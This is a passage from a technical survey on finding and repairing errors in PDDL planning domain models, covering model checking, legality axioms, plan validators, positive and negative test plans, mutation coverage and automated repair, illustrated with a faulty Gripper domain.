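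The property *p*′ holds if no run both violates *p* and reaches *g*. The method also adds the condition ¬*g* to every action, so that a run stops as soon as it reaches the goal. If the model checker finds a violation of *p*′, it has found an unsafe plan. If an exhaustive search finds none, every plan for this goal satisfies *p*. A second version gives a planner the violation of *p* as a constraint on the states that the plan must pass through.

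They tried both versions on Cave Diving, a domain from the 2014 planning competition. A diver has to photograph an underwater location and return to the surface, and uses up one oxygen tank for each swim and each photo. The property says that the diver must never be away from the entrance without a full tank within reach. They simplified the domain to a single diver and allowed repeated dives, then ran four checks:

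| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Property only | the diver takes one tank, swims in and drowns |
| Property and the photo, but not the return | the diver takes two tanks, takes the photo and drowns |
| Property and full goal, but the run may continue after the goal | the diver completes the task, dives again and drowns |
| Full method | no violation |

They ran the third check with Spin only, and the others with both Spin and the planner MIPS-XXL.

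How much the objection matters depends on the property. The cave model correctly allows a diver to swim in with too little oxygen, because real divers can do that. The property describes how a good plan should behave, so it makes sense to check it only on plans. "A gripper never holds two balls" instead describes what is physically possible. Any violation shows that the model is wrong, whether or not the sequence reaches a goal, so an unconstrained check is better.

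The goal-constrained definition can even hide such an error. Suppose a modeller checks Gripper with fault A against a goal that mentions only ball1. Any plan in which the gripper also picks up ball2 contains a shorter plan without that step, so it does not count under Shrinah and Eder's definition. It would count if the goal mentioned both balls. Their procedure is less strict than the definition, because it stops runs at the goal but does not remove detours before it. It would therefore report the unnecessary second `pick`, which helps the modeller in this case.

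Shrinah and Eder acknowledge that their method verifies a model for only one goal at a time, and only for planners that never return plans with unnecessary steps. They consider the restriction to one goal acceptable because planners also work on one goal at a time. They add that earlier methods did not verify a model in general either, because they needed a ground model and a specific initial state. For applications with few possible goals, they suggest repeating the check for each one.

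### The cost of searching

Both kinds of model checking must decide whether a ground model can reach a state with certain facts. This is the same problem as deciding whether a planning task has a plan, which is PSPACE-hard, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case. With one gripper and *n* balls, the correct Gripper model has 2ⁿ · (*n* + 2) reachable states, which is 16 for two balls and about 23 million for twenty.

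Shrinah and Eder measured how much computation their method needed on artificial models with a few counters that actions could raise or lower by one. To fit the search into 10 GB of memory, they used four counters with 32 values each or five with 16, about a million states in both cases. When there was an error before the goal, their method examined more states than an unconstrained check because it had to continue from the error to the goal. When there was no error, Spin examined fewer states with their method because it did not search beyond the goal. With MIPS-XXL, the overhead of the constraint outweighed this saving once the goal was more than three steps away.

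Checking small tasks is the practical approach. Two balls are enough to expose both faults in the one-gripper model, but no general rule gives the number of objects needed, and passing the check with two balls does not prove that the model would pass with three. Invariant synthesis covers any number of objects but finds only certain patterns. For models in the situation calculus, one can also use logic to prove that a property holds in all reachable states, without searching through them.

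### Which initial states are legal

Even an invariant that covers any number of balls depends on the initial state. If a problem lists both `(free hand)` and `(carry ball1 hand)`, the count starts at two and the proof does not apply. PDDL allows this because the domain model has no place for rules about which problems make sense. *Reasoning about domains with PDDL* (2018) criticizes this gap, using the example of a block that starts on top of itself.

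Grundke, Röger and Helmert (2024), in *Formal Representations of Classical Planning Domains*, propose adding such rules as axioms, a feature of PDDL for deriving facts from other facts. A special predicate `legal` must be derivable from the initial state. For Gripper, some of the rules could look like this:

```
illegal() ← ∃b,g (free(g) ∧ carry(b,g))
illegal() ← ∃g (¬free(g) ∧ ¬∃b carry(b,g))
legal()   ← ¬illegal()
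```

The second rule would catch a problem that is missing `(free hand)`, a mistake that is easy to confuse with fault B. Axioms can also be recursive, so they can define "above" in a tower of blocks and rule out circular towers.

Grundke and colleagues also let these rules refer to the goal. They copy each goal fact into the initial state under a new name, such as `at-goal` for `at`. All tasks then share the same goal, which requires the matching `at` fact to be true for every `at-goal` fact. A rule that every ball needs an `at-goal` fact would then catch a goal that leaves out ball2.

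For a fixed domain, a program can check the rules in polynomial time. If the objects are also given an arbitrary order, the rules can express every property testable in polynomial time. In some domains, this includes whether a task has a solution. In Transport, where trucks deliver packages, a task is solvable if, for each package, some truck with spare capacity can reach both the package's starting point and its destination. This gives the modeller a strong test, because if a task satisfies the rules but a complete planner proves that it has no plan, either the domain model or the rules must be wrong.

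Grundke, Röger and Helmert (2026), in *Verifinsta*, turned the proposal into a tool. The tool removes all actions from the model and makes `legal` the goal, so the task has a plan (the empty one) exactly when the initial state is legal. They ran it on 1,688 tasks in nine domains from the learning track of the 2023 planning competition. The tool found 1,560 tasks legal and 13 illegal, and ran out of time or memory on the other 115, which were among the largest.

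Only one of the 13 looks like a plain mistake. It marks a tile as clear although a robot is standing on it. The other 12 differ from the tasks that the competition's generators produce, which the rules were supposed to describe. All 13 are very small and seem to be at least partly hand-made.

The rules themselves contained more serious errors. In a domain about making sandwiches for children, the tool at first rejected 127 of 188 tasks. Most of these were fine by the generator's standards and were rejected because the rules tied the number of bread portions to the number of sandwiches instead of the number of children. Some rules for other domains used variables that did not exist. A reported violation may therefore come from a mistake in the rules or in the model.

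A program that could suggest the rules would save work. *Reasoning about domains with PDDL* included first results on extracting such rules from mutexes, and Gestrin, Fichte and Seipp presented *Automatically Uncovering Intended Domain Constraints in Automated Planning* at the workshop KEPS (2026). Any method that derives constraints from the model alone can derive constraints that reflect the model's errors. From Gripper with fault B, for example, such a method could correctly derive that an occupied gripper never becomes free again, and someone who knows the real gripper would have to reject that rule.

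## Testing the model with plans whose outcome is known

Invariants and safety properties describe every state the model can reach. People who know an application well may find these hard to write, but they can often judge whether a particular plan would work. A modeller can turn these judgements into tests by running each plan in the model and comparing the result with what happens in the world.

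### What a plan validator does

*VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes a validator first built for the third planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. The validator reads a domain model, a problem and a plan. Starting from the initial state, it checks each action's preconditions in the current state, then applies the action's effects to get the next state. After the last action, it checks whether the goal holds. Because a validator does not search, it can handle plans much longer than a planner could find.

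Without options, VAL reports only that a plan failed. With verbose output, it names the failed actions and can add advice for each unmet precondition. If the precondition is a single fact, the advice is to make that fact true, or false if the action requires it to be false. If the precondition is a list of facts, VAL mentions only the unmet ones, and if it is a choice between conditions, VAL lists the alternatives. Howey and colleagues give the example of a factory machine whose start action has a long, complicated precondition but fails only because nobody has switched the machine on.

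Here is the correct seven-step Gripper plan in the model with fault B, where `drop` lacks the effect `(free ?g)`:

| Step | Unmet preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | `at-robby room-a`, `at ball1 room-a`, `at ball2 room-a`, `free hand` |
| 1. `pick ball1 room-a hand` | none | `at-robby room-a`, `at ball2 room-a`, `carry ball1 hand` |
| 2. `move room-a room-b` | none | `at-robby room-b`, `at ball2 room-a`, `carry ball1 hand` |
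| 3. `drop ball1 room-b hand` | none | `at-robby room-b`, `at ball2 room-a`, `at ball1 room-b` |
| 4. `move room-b room-a` | none | `at-robby room-a`, `at ball2 room-a`, `at ball1 room-b` |
| 5. `pick ball2 room-a hand` | `free hand` | |

The advice at step 5 is to make `free hand` true, without specifying which action could do that. Howey and colleagues wrote the advice for people planning space operations, who trust the model and correct the plan. If the plan is known to work, the same advice means the model needs correcting.

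The error can be in an earlier step than the one that fails. Here `pick` is correct, and the missing line belongs to `drop`, two steps earlier. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) uses VAL and known-good plans to correct models drafted by a language model. It mentions two possible causes of a failed step, a wrong precondition in the failed action or a missing effect in an earlier one. A modeller can tell them apart by tracing the missing fact backwards. Step 1 made `free hand` false, and the only later action that should have restored it is the `drop` in step 3.

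### Where the expected outcome comes from

With fault A, where `pick` lacks the precondition `(free ?g)`, a planner can return the impossible five-step plan in which one gripper carries both balls. VAL accepts this plan if the modeller validates it against the same model, because VAL only checks that the planner followed the model correctly. Linköping University accordingly tells its students that VAL's validator is mainly useful for people who are writing a planner. *ALPSBench* (2026) shows that a model can produce executable plans and still be wrong. Nine language models wrote PDDL that was mostly legal and produced executable plans, but these plans were rarely valid in the true domain.

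The expected outcome therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as an expert, a log, a simulator or a trial. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) describes how to involve an expert who cannot read PDDL. The expert suggests a plan, and a validator finds the step whose preconditions are not met in the model. A program then translates the unmet preconditions, and the descriptions of all actions up to that step, into ordinary language for the expert to check. Experts may notice a constraint only when they see a finished plan that violates it.

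For robots, Lin and colleagues suggest getting the outcome of each action from a motion planner, a program that works out whether the arm can physically make a movement. Logs are easy to collect, but they tend to contain plans that people already expected to work, and a logged run may have failed because a ball slipped rather than because the plan was wrong. A simulator is itself a model, so it may repeat the planning model's mistakes if the same person wrote both. Trials avoid this problem but take time and can damage equipment.

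### Positive and negative test plans

The model must accept a positive test plan, which is known to work in the world, and reject a negative test plan, which is known to fail.

Positive test plans cannot find fault A, however many the modeller runs, because a plan that works with a precondition also works without it. Running the five-step plan once as a negative test exposes the fault.

The negative test plans do not help detect fault B. In a model like Gripper, every plan that should fail still fails when an error makes the model too restrictive. The seven-step plan, however, exposes the fault at step 5.

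Lin and colleagues saw the effect of this in their hand-made Gripper model, which has both faults. They gave the model to a program that computes repairs from test plans. The program found nothing to repair in any of five runs when it had only positive plans, but it restored both missing lines every time when it also had negative plans. The results were the same for a block-stacking model from which they had removed the precondition that a block must have nothing on top of it.

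A negative test should also specify which step fails, as Lin and colleagues require. Otherwise the model can reject the plan for the wrong reason. Suppose the plan consists only of the two `pick` actions, and the goal is to have both balls in room B. Even with fault A, the model rejects this plan because it stops short of the goal, so the test passes and the fault remains. If the test specifies the step, everything before that step also serves as a positive test:

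```
1. pick ball1 room-a hand
2. drop ball1 room-a hand
3. pick ball1 room-a hand
4. pick ball2 room-a hand    ; must fail here
```

Step 4 succeeds if the model has fault A, whether or not it also has fault B. If the model has only fault B, step 3 already fails. This one test therefore detects all three faulty versions.

Trials can reveal fault C, the locked door, which checks of the text and the reachable states cannot find, but only if someone runs a trial with the door locked. In that trial, the seven-step plan fails at step 2, although the model accepts it. Suppose the same plan worked on another day, when the door was open. The problem file is identical on both days because the model has no predicate for doors, so the plan is now both a positive and a negative test. No choice of preconditions and effects can satisfy both tests, so the modeller can conclude that the vocabulary is incomplete.

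### Building a test set

An obvious rule is to use every action at least once, but this is too weak. The one-ball plan (pick, move, drop) uses all three action schemas and still passes with fault B, because nothing needs the gripper after the ball is down. To test an effect, the plan must contain something that depends on it. Each kind of line in an action schema therefore needs its own kind of test:

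- For a precondition, a negative test plan must fail at a step where this precondition is the only unmet one.
- For an effect that makes a fact true, a later action or the goal of a positive test plan must need the fact, and nothing else may supply it.
- For an effect that makes a fact false, a negative test plan must fail because the fact is gone.

Gripper has six preconditions, four effects that make a fact true and four that make a fact false. Leaving out one at a time gives 14 models with one seeded error each. The one-ball plan detects three of these errors. The seven-step plan detects four, which are all the missing positive effects. The remaining ten errors make the model too permissive, and six negative test plans are enough to find them:

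| Plan (only the last step must fail) | Missing lines it detects |
|---|---|
| Move from A to B, move from A to B again | in `move`, the precondition and the deletion of `at-robby` |
| Move from A to B, pick up ball1 in A | in `pick`, the precondition `at-robby` |
| Pick up ball1, pick up ball2 | in `pick`, the precondition and the deletion of `free` |
| Take ball1 to B, return to A, pick up ball1 in A | in `pick`, the precondition and the deletion of `at` |
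| Pick up ball1, drop it, drop it again | in `drop`, the precondition and the deletion of `carry` |
| Pick up ball1 in A, drop it in B without moving | in `drop`, the precondition `at-robby` |

Six is also the minimum, because each plan has only one failing step and can isolate only one precondition. Writing this many tests is less work than it sounds, since nothing after the failing step matters. Lin and colleagues added random errors to 15 competition domains. In four of them, the negative plans failed within the first three steps on average, while the positive plans averaged between 27 and 135 steps, depending on the domain.

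The tests should also vary the number of objects, because some errors don't show up in the smallest tasks, as with fault B in the one-ball task. If a planner finds no plan for a large task, Linköping University recommends reducing the goal until the planner finds one, and compares this to unit testing in programming. In its example, drones must deliver 50 crates. If the planner can find a plan for delivering a few crates to one location but not for the full task, the mistake may be in how the model describes returning to the depot for more. Fault B produces this pattern in Gripper.

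### Measuring how much the tests cover

Software engineers use seeded errors to measure their tests and call the method mutation testing. Each altered version of a program is a mutant, and a test kills the mutant if it detects the change. *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (2025) applies this to models that planners do not use but that people also write from a description in words. A mutant might replace the constraint *x* + *y* ≤ 8 with *x* + *y* ≤ 7. If the tests kill *K* of *M* mutants, the mutation coverage is

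*K* / *M* × 100%.

The seven-step plan alone has a coverage of 29% on the 14 Gripper mutants, and adding the six negative plans raises it to 100%. Planning researchers do not seem to have published such scores for test plans. *Mutation Guided Metamorphic Testing of Optimality in AI Planning* (2024) uses mutation to test planners, looking for cases where they return a suboptimal plan.

Full coverage is not always possible, because some mutants behave exactly like the original. If a seeded error adds `(at-robby ?r)` to the effects of `drop`, no test can detect it, since `drop` already requires this fact. In *D-VAL*, Shrinah, Long and Eder (2021) present a tool that can prove that two models solve the same problems for any set of objects. It took less than 43 seconds on the competition domains they tried, but it assumes that actions delete only facts they require and add only facts they do not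 require. The redundant effect in `drop` violates this assumption, and so does fault A.

Testers can also measure coverage against requirements instead of lines in the model. *PDVer, a Tool to Verify PDDL Planning Domains* (Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat, 2009) reports that engineers at NASA Ames checked planning models against flight rules by hand, relying on their own expertise and with no guarantee of coverage. For example, a flight rule may require a rover to stow its instruments before it moves. PDVer generates tests from such rules using MC/DC, a criterion that developers of the most critical avionics software have to meet. The tests must make each elementary condition in a decision both true and false, and show that it can change the result independently. For "*a* or *b*", three cases are enough: only *a* is true, only *b* is true, and neither is true.

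Raimondi and colleagues extend the criterion to rules about sequences of states. Take the rule F(*a* ∨ *b*), which means that *a* or *b* must be true at some point. The test for *a* is

F(*a* ∨ *b*) ∧ G ¬*b*.

One test describes a run in which *b* is never true, so the rule holds only because of *a*. PDVer writes this as a PDDL constraint, and a planner searches for a plan that satisfies it. The planner should find a plan if the test is positive, but any plan it finds in a negative test reveals an error in the domain model.

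The result is harder to interpret when the planner finds no plan. The planner may have run out of time, or it may have a bug like the one that *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* exposed in the planner Madagascar. The test may also not suit the problem. In one of Raimondi and colleagues' examples, a rover that visits a waypoint must eventually analyse the rock there. The planner found no plan when the test covered all waypoints at once, but it found one when the test covered a single waypoint. They attribute the failure to the problem, not to an error in the domain model.

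Negative tests are the easiest to misread, because a planner that gives up looks the same as one that has correctly ruled out every plan. To distinguish the two, the planner can output a certificate, a proof that no plan exists, which a separate program can check. *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning* describes such a program, whose correctness has been proved in the language Lean.

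PDVer covers only what the flight rules mention, so if no rule mentions the gripper, a complete set of tests may never reveal fault A.

### Watching the plan

A modeller can also look for errors by watching a plan instead of reading it. *Planimation* (2020) describes a tool that animates plans. The tool is intended for models that are syntactically correct but do not describe what the modeller had in mind. With fault A, the animation could show one gripper holding two balls. Anyone who knows the real gripper would see the problem, and the modeller could save the plan as a negative test.

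With Fault B, the two-ball task has no plan to animate. The one-ball plan looks normal unless the animation shows whether the gripper is free. Someone has to specify how each part of the model should look, in a separate animation language, and may leave out a predicate that seems unimportant. An animation also cannot show things that are missing from the model, such as a locked door.

There is little evidence on how much animation helps. The programme of the *Workshop of the UK Planning and Scheduling Special Interest Group 2026* (2026) lists De Pellegrin and Petrick's user study of PDSim, which simulates plans in a game engine, but gives no results. Strobel and Kirsch tested other visual aids. They report that people found 36% more errors with syntax highlighting, and answered questions about the type hierarchy in 48% less time with a diagram of the types. According to *Planning in the Wild*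 (2015), the test had eight participants who knew some Lisp but no PDDL. In the debugging tasks, they had six minutes to find as many as possible of the 17 errors in a 54-line model. With so few people, both percentages are rough estimates, and they may not apply to experienced modellers.

### Errors in the validator

All of these tests rely on the validator's result, and validators have bugs too. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, wrote the rules of a large part of PDDL in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They proved that their validator accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid under these rules. Their definition of a valid plan takes 50 lines, compared with 224 in VAL and 163 in another validator, INVAL, so it is easier to check by reading.

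They compared the three validators on problems from past planning competitions. VAL crashed on 111 of them, but it gave wrong verdicts only on other examples. In one, an action requires `(P OA OB)` and the state contains `(P O AOB)`. These facts are about different objects, but they look the same without the spaces, and VAL treated them as equal. It could therefore accept a plan that should fail.

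VAL also sometimes rejected a valid plan if one of its actions had no preconditions. This could distort a measurement with seeded errors. For example, removing the only precondition of `move` in Gripper produces such an action. If VAL then rejected the seven-step plan, a positive test would seem to have detected an error that positive tests cannot detect. INVAL ran forever on models with cyclic types. Abdulaziz and Lammich reported the bugs to the developers.

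The verified validator was much faster than INVAL and about as fast as VAL on most domains. The proof does not cover its parser, so the validator could still misread a file. The proof also does not show that the model is right. With fault A, the five-step plan follows the rules of PDDL, so a verified validator has to accept it.

*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) extended the approach to actions that take time and can overlap. On plans for domains from the 2014 competition, its validator gave the same result as VAL in every case. It was slower, but never took more than a second. Results can differ on other plans because VAL requires the user to set a minimum gap between interfering actions, and rejects otherwise valid plans if that gap is too large. The verified validator calculates with exact fractions and accepts any gap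 greater than zero. If VAL rejects a positive test plan with durations, the modeller should therefore try a smaller gap before changing the model.

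## Repairing a model from plans that should work and plans that should fail

A failed test shows that the model is wrong, but it rarely shows which line to change. Fault B, the missing effect `(free ?g)` in `drop`, makes the seven-step Gripper plan fail at step 5. Adding the effect would make the plan work, but so would deleting the precondition `(free ?g)` from `pick`. Repair programs search for a small set of such edits that makes the model agree with what the modeller knows about the world. Sometimes the modeller knows only that a task should have a plan and that the planner finds none.

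### When the planner finds no plan

The oldest of these methods changes the problem and leaves the domain model as it is. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, worked with a household robot whose vision component sometimes failed to detect an object on a table. Any task that needed the object then had no plan, and the researchers wanted the robot to explain why. Their explanation, called an excuse, is a change to the initial state that would make the task solvable. An excuse may add objects but not remove them, and it may not change a fact that could contribute to the goal, since the easiest excuse would then be that the goal is already true.

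In an example from Göbelbecker and colleagues, a robot has to reach room 1 but stands in front of two locked doors. The key to room 1 is in room 2, and the key to room 2 is in room 1. Many changes, which they call excuses, would make the task solvable. An excuse is acceptable if no smaller part of it would be enough, which rules out moving both keys to the robot. An acceptable excuse is good if no other excuse explains it. "Door 1 should be unlocked" is not good, because the robot could unlock the door itself if it had the key. Two excuses can also explain each other. If door 2 were open, the robot could eventually get its key, and with that key it could open door 2. Göbelbecker and colleagues then accept both excuses. Among the good excuses, they prefer the one that minimizes a cost function.

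This works well when the error is in the problem. If the author of the two-ball task forgot `(free hand)` in the initial state, adding it is both an excuse and the right correction. With fault B, the method has to change the problem even though the error is in the domain model. It cannot change the balls' positions, because the goal mentions them, but it can add a second gripper. The two-ball task then has a plan, but a task with three balls would still fail.

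Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues (2023), in *A Planning Approach to Repair Domains with Incomplete Action Effects*, make the same point with a bartending domain. If the author forgets that cleaning a glass makes it clean, declaring the glass clean at the start helps only until it gets dirty again. Their method looks for the missing effect instead. It turns the unsolvable task into a new planning task in which the planner may repair the model while it plans. After each action, the planner can attach a new effect to it, at a cost, before it closes the action and continues. For fault B, the result could begin like this, in simplified notation:

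```
pick ball1 room-a hand
close pick
move room-a room-b
close move
drop ball1 room-b hand
fix drop free              ; give drop a new effect
add-fix drop free hand     ; the effect makes this fact true
close drop
```

The rest of the plan moves ball2 as usual. Once the planner has used an action, it can no longer add a new kind of effect to that action. The planner incurs an extra penalty for adding an effect that makes a fact false, because otherwise it might remove an obstacle from the model instead of finding a way around it.

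A different plan needs just as many fixes. The planner can add `free` as an effect of `pick`, so that the gripper is free again as soon as it has picked up a ball. The gripper then carries both balls at once, and the repaired model is wrong in the same way as the model with fault A. Gragera and colleagues add a bias towards more desirable repairs, but both repairs meet the requirement that the task be solvable.

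Welt, Lodemann and colleagues (2025), in *Calculating Optimal Corrections for Unsolvable Planning Problems*, remove whole state variables. Their tasks use variables that can take several values, such as the robot's current room, instead of separate true-or-false facts. The program looks for the smallest set of variables whose removal from all preconditions, effects and states makes the task solvable. It never removes a variable that appears in the goal.

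Welt and colleagues use each failure to narrow the search, rather than trying every single variable, then every pair, and so on. If the task remains unsolvable after the program has removed a set of variables, every correction must include at least one variable outside that set. The program therefore enlarges the set while the task stays unsolvable, which leaves few variables outside it. In Gripper with fault B, only two variables do not appear in the goal: the robot's room and whether the hand is free. Removing the room variable does not help, so the correction must include the hand variable, and a last planner call confirms that removing it is enough.

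This is a useful diagnosis because it shows the modeller that the problem is with `free`, but using it as the repair would again let one gripper carry any number of balls.

Welt and colleagues tested the method on modified tasks from a 2016 competition on unsolvable problems. Summed across domains, it found 329 corrections for 388 tasks, while trying every subset found 50. The subset method found no corrections of more than about twelve variables within the time limit, although it was sometimes faster when the correction was very small. The researchers note that the errors in these tasks may not resemble those people make, and that they know of no collection of real ones.

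A method that only requires a plan to exist cannot find an error that only makes the model too permissive, because such an error never removes a plan. The modeller has to supply more information, and the most specific kind is a complete plan. In *On the Gains from Using Action Observations in Domain Repair*, Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues study the case between these two, where the program is given some observed actions.

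### Repair as a hitting-set problem

Lin, Grastien and Bercher (2023), in *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, start from a flawed model and one or more positive test plans that it rejects. They break every possible correction into atomic repairs. An atomic repair removes one predicate from the preconditions or effects of one action schema, or adds one to its effects. The predicate may use only the action's own parameters.

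Even so, Gripper with fault B has 26 atomic repairs, and these form about 67 million different sets. The program avoids most of them by working with conflicts. A conflict is a set of atomic repairs of which the model needs at least one, because without any of them some test would still fail. The program repeats four steps:

1. Find a smallest set of repairs that contains at least one member of every conflict found so far. Mathematicians call this a minimum hitting set. At the start there are no conflicts, so the set is empty.
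2. Apply these repairs to the original model and simulate the test plans.
3. If every test passes, return the repairs.
4. Otherwise, derive a new conflict from a test that failed, and go back to step 1.

The program always returns a smallest possible set of repairs. Any set that passes the tests must contain a member of every conflict. The program's candidate is a smallest set that contains a member of every conflict found so far, so it cannot be larger than any set that passes. If the candidate passes the tests, no smaller set can, and the program does not need to compute the remaining conflicts.

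To derive a conflict from a failed positive plan, the program takes the first unmet precondition and goes backwards through the plan. It collects every edit that could make the missing fact true in time, and stops at the action that deleted it. With fault B, the missing fact is `free hand` at step 5. The moves cannot affect it, and the conflict contains four edits:

- remove the precondition `(free ?g)` from `pick`
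- add the effect `(free ?g)` to `drop`
- add the effect `(free ?g)` to `pick`
- remove the effect `(not (free ?g))` from `pick`

Any one of these edits makes the seven-step plan valid, so the program may return any of them. Only the edit to `drop` is correct, because the other three let the gripper hold both balls.

A negative test plan rules out three of the four edits. In the world, `pick ball1 room-a hand` followed by `pick ball2 room-a hand` must fail at the second step, and only the edit to `drop` preserves that failure in the model. The flawed model already rejects this plan, so the plan reveals no existing error, but it stops the program from introducing a new one.

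### Adding plans that must fail

Lin and colleagues extended the algorithm to negative plans in 2025. The loop stays the same, but the program now also has to find edits that make a given step fail. To do this, it may add preconditions, which could never make a positive plan work.

Take fault A, where `pick` lacks the precondition `(free ?g)`, and the same plan of two picks. The flawed model accepts both steps. To build a conflict, the program goes through all facts and collects the edits that could leave the second step with an unmet precondition. It can add a precondition to `pick`, requiring a fact to be true or to be false, or it can make the first step destroy something that the second step needs. This gives seven edits, all of them to `pick`:

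| Edit to `pick` | First pick | Second pick |
|---|---|---|
| require `(free ?g)` | works | fails |
| add the effect `(not (at-robby ?r))` | works | fails |
| require `(carry ?b ?g)` | fails | |
| require `(free ?g)`, `(at ?b ?r)` or `(at-robby ?r)` to be false (three edits) | fails | |
| require `(carry ?b ?g)` to be false | works | works |

The last edit blocks nothing alone. The program includes it because it could do so together with another edit.

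Only the edits in the first two rows pass the test. The first is the correct repair. The second makes the robot lose its position when it picks up a ball, so it cannot pick up another. With this negative plan alone, the two edits are equally good.

The seven-step plan, used as a positive test, rules out the wrong repair on its own. Under that repair, the robot is in neither room after the first pick, so it cannot move. The program derives a conditional conflict from this failure: if `pick` deletes the robot's position, the model also needs another edit, such as removing the precondition of `move`. The wrong repair therefore now takes two edits, while the right one still takes one.

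Conditional conflicts are necessary because a repair can cause new failures. When a model has only positive preconditions and the tests are all positive, the program only makes edits that loosen the model, and adding more of them does no harm. This is no longer true once there are negative preconditions or negative plans. For instance, if the program makes `(carry ?b ?g)` a precondition of pick, the first pick fails, and no earlier step could make the fact true. The resulting conflict has a condition but no way to satisfy it, so the program never tries that edit again.

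Two tests are not always enough to identify the correct repair. If the model has both fault A and fault B, the two correct edits pass the tests with the two-pick plan and the seven-step plan. A wrong pair of edits also passes both tests: `pick` deletes the robot's position, and `move` no longer requires one. The robot then has no position from the time it picks up a ball until it moves to a room. A third test rules out this pair by having the robot pick up ball1, drop it in the same room, pick it up again and then try to pick up ball2. Only the last step should fail, but with the wrong edits the drop fails because the robot has no position.

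No repair satisfies contradictory tests, such as those the locked door can produce. Lin and colleagues point out that their algorithm never stops when given such tests.

### How many seeded errors the programs correct

For the 2023 experiments, Lin and colleagues put errors into 38 domains from the collection that comes with the planner Fast Downward. They chose 10%, 30% or 50% of the action schemas and added a precondition, added an effect or removed an effect in each one. This produced 5,460 pairs of a flawed model and a plan that the correct model accepts. The program repaired the model in all but one pair within half a second.

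Of the atomic repairs the program returned, 72.63% undid a seeded error, compared with 76.43% when it had plans for several tasks in the same domain. About one repair in four therefore made the test plans work without correcting a seeded error.

These percentages count only the edits that the program made, not the errors it missed. A given plan may not reveal every error. Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot later used 4,655 of the same test cases and found that 1,499, about a third, needed no repair because the flawed model already accepted the plan. In those cases, the test would not have shown a modeller that the model had errors.

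In the 2025 experiment, Lin and colleagues chose 20% of the schemas in each domain and gave each one an error that loosens the model, then chose 20% again and gave each one an error that tightens it. For test plans, they used a planner to search for plans that are valid in one of the two models but not the other. This left 15 domains with both positive and negative plans. They ran each program five times because the hitting-set solver chooses at random between repairs of the same size.

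Precision is the share of returned repairs that correct a seeded error, and recall is the share of seeded errors that the repairs correct. Averaged over the 15 domains, the results were:

| Test plans | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Positive and negative | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Negative plans raised recall in every domain but one, where it stayed the same. Much of this gain was expected because positive plans rarely expose errors that make the model too permissive. Negative plans did not make the individual edits more reliable. Lin and colleagues write that precision was higher in more than half of the domains, but their table shows it higher in five, equal in three and lower in seven. They attribute the lower values to the solver's random choices.

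The recall of 0.44 matters more to someone who wants to trust the model. Every repaired model agreed with all of its test plans, yet on average more than half of the seeded errors remained. More plans did not guarantee a better result. In the card game FreeCell, 182 plans led to a recall of 0.55, while eight plans were enough to correct every error in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

Adding negative plans also made the program slower, because it had many more preconditions to consider. It still repaired almost all of the domains within 100 seconds, and many within ten.

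Positive plans alone revealed no errors in Gripper with faults A and B or in the block-stacking model without its `clear` precondition, but they did help in a third model that Lin and colleagues damaged by hand. In this model, also about stacking blocks, the researchers removed the fact that the hand is empty from the preconditions of `unstack` and the effects of `stack`. The damage resembles that in Gripper, but another action, `pickup`, still requires an empty hand. The missing effect therefore makes some good plans fail, and positive plans alone reached a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.30. With negative plans, the program corrected every error in this model too.

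### Repair as constraint solving

Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot give the whole question to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values of variables that satisfy a list of conditions. For each atomic repair *r*, a variable δᵣ is 1 if the solver uses the repair and 0 otherwise. Each precondition and existing effect in the test plan is active unless a repair removes it, and each possible new effect is active only if a repair adds it.

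The solver must then find a supporting effect for every active precondition and every goal fact. The effect has to come earlier in the plan, give the required fact the required value, and last until the plan needs it, with no other effect changing the fact in between. Subject to this, the solver minimises

Σ δᵣ,

the number of repairs. It first allows none, which amounts to validating the plan, then one, then two, until it finds a solution.

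With a limit of 60 seconds per case, this method found a smallest repair for 4,648 of the 4,655 test cases, and the 2023 hitting-set program found one for 4,623. The new method was slower in 88% of cases but needed less than a second for 95% of them, so a modeller using complete plans would hardly notice the difference.

The difference is much larger for lifted test plans, in which the modeller replaces some of the objects with placeholders. The model passes if at least one way of filling them in gives a valid plan. Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot compared their method with an earlier one by Bavandpour and colleagues, which extends a plan step by step and calls on the hitting-set approach. The table shows how many of 440 cases each method solved within 900 seconds, for plans of up to 15 actions:

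| Share of placeholders | Earlier method, exhaustive | Earlier method, faster but incomplete | Constraint solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 275 | 288 | 440 |
| 66% | 197 | 287 | 440 |
| 100% | 102 | 202 | 437 |

Placeholders save work but weaken the test. Suppose the model of a two-gripper robot has fault B, and the modeller uses a placeholder for the gripper in every step of the seven-step plan. The solver can use one gripper for the first ball and the other for the second, so the model passes without repair.

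The constraint method accepts only one positive plan so far. Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot expect support for more to be straightforward. They are less sure about negative plans, because the solver would have to ensure that some precondition is not met, which changes the problem considerably.

### How hard repair is in theory

Repairing a model is easier than planning when a complete plan is given. For ground models, deciding whether *k* atomic repairs are enough is NP-complete, as Lin and Bercher proved for positive plans in 2021. A program can check a proposed repair quickly by simulating the plans, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

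The 2025 paper by Lin and colleagues proves that negative plans alone make the problem just as hard, using a reduction that also shows why hitting sets suit it. The reduction takes any collection of sets and builds a model with one fact for every element and a single action that has no preconditions. For each set, it creates a task whose initial state contains every fact except those in the set, and requires the action to fail there. The action fails only if it gains a precondition from that set, so the fewest preconditions that make it fail in all tasks form a minimum hitting set. For lifted models, the exact difficulty is still open. The problem is at least NP-hard, and the upper bound, NEXPTIME, is much higher.

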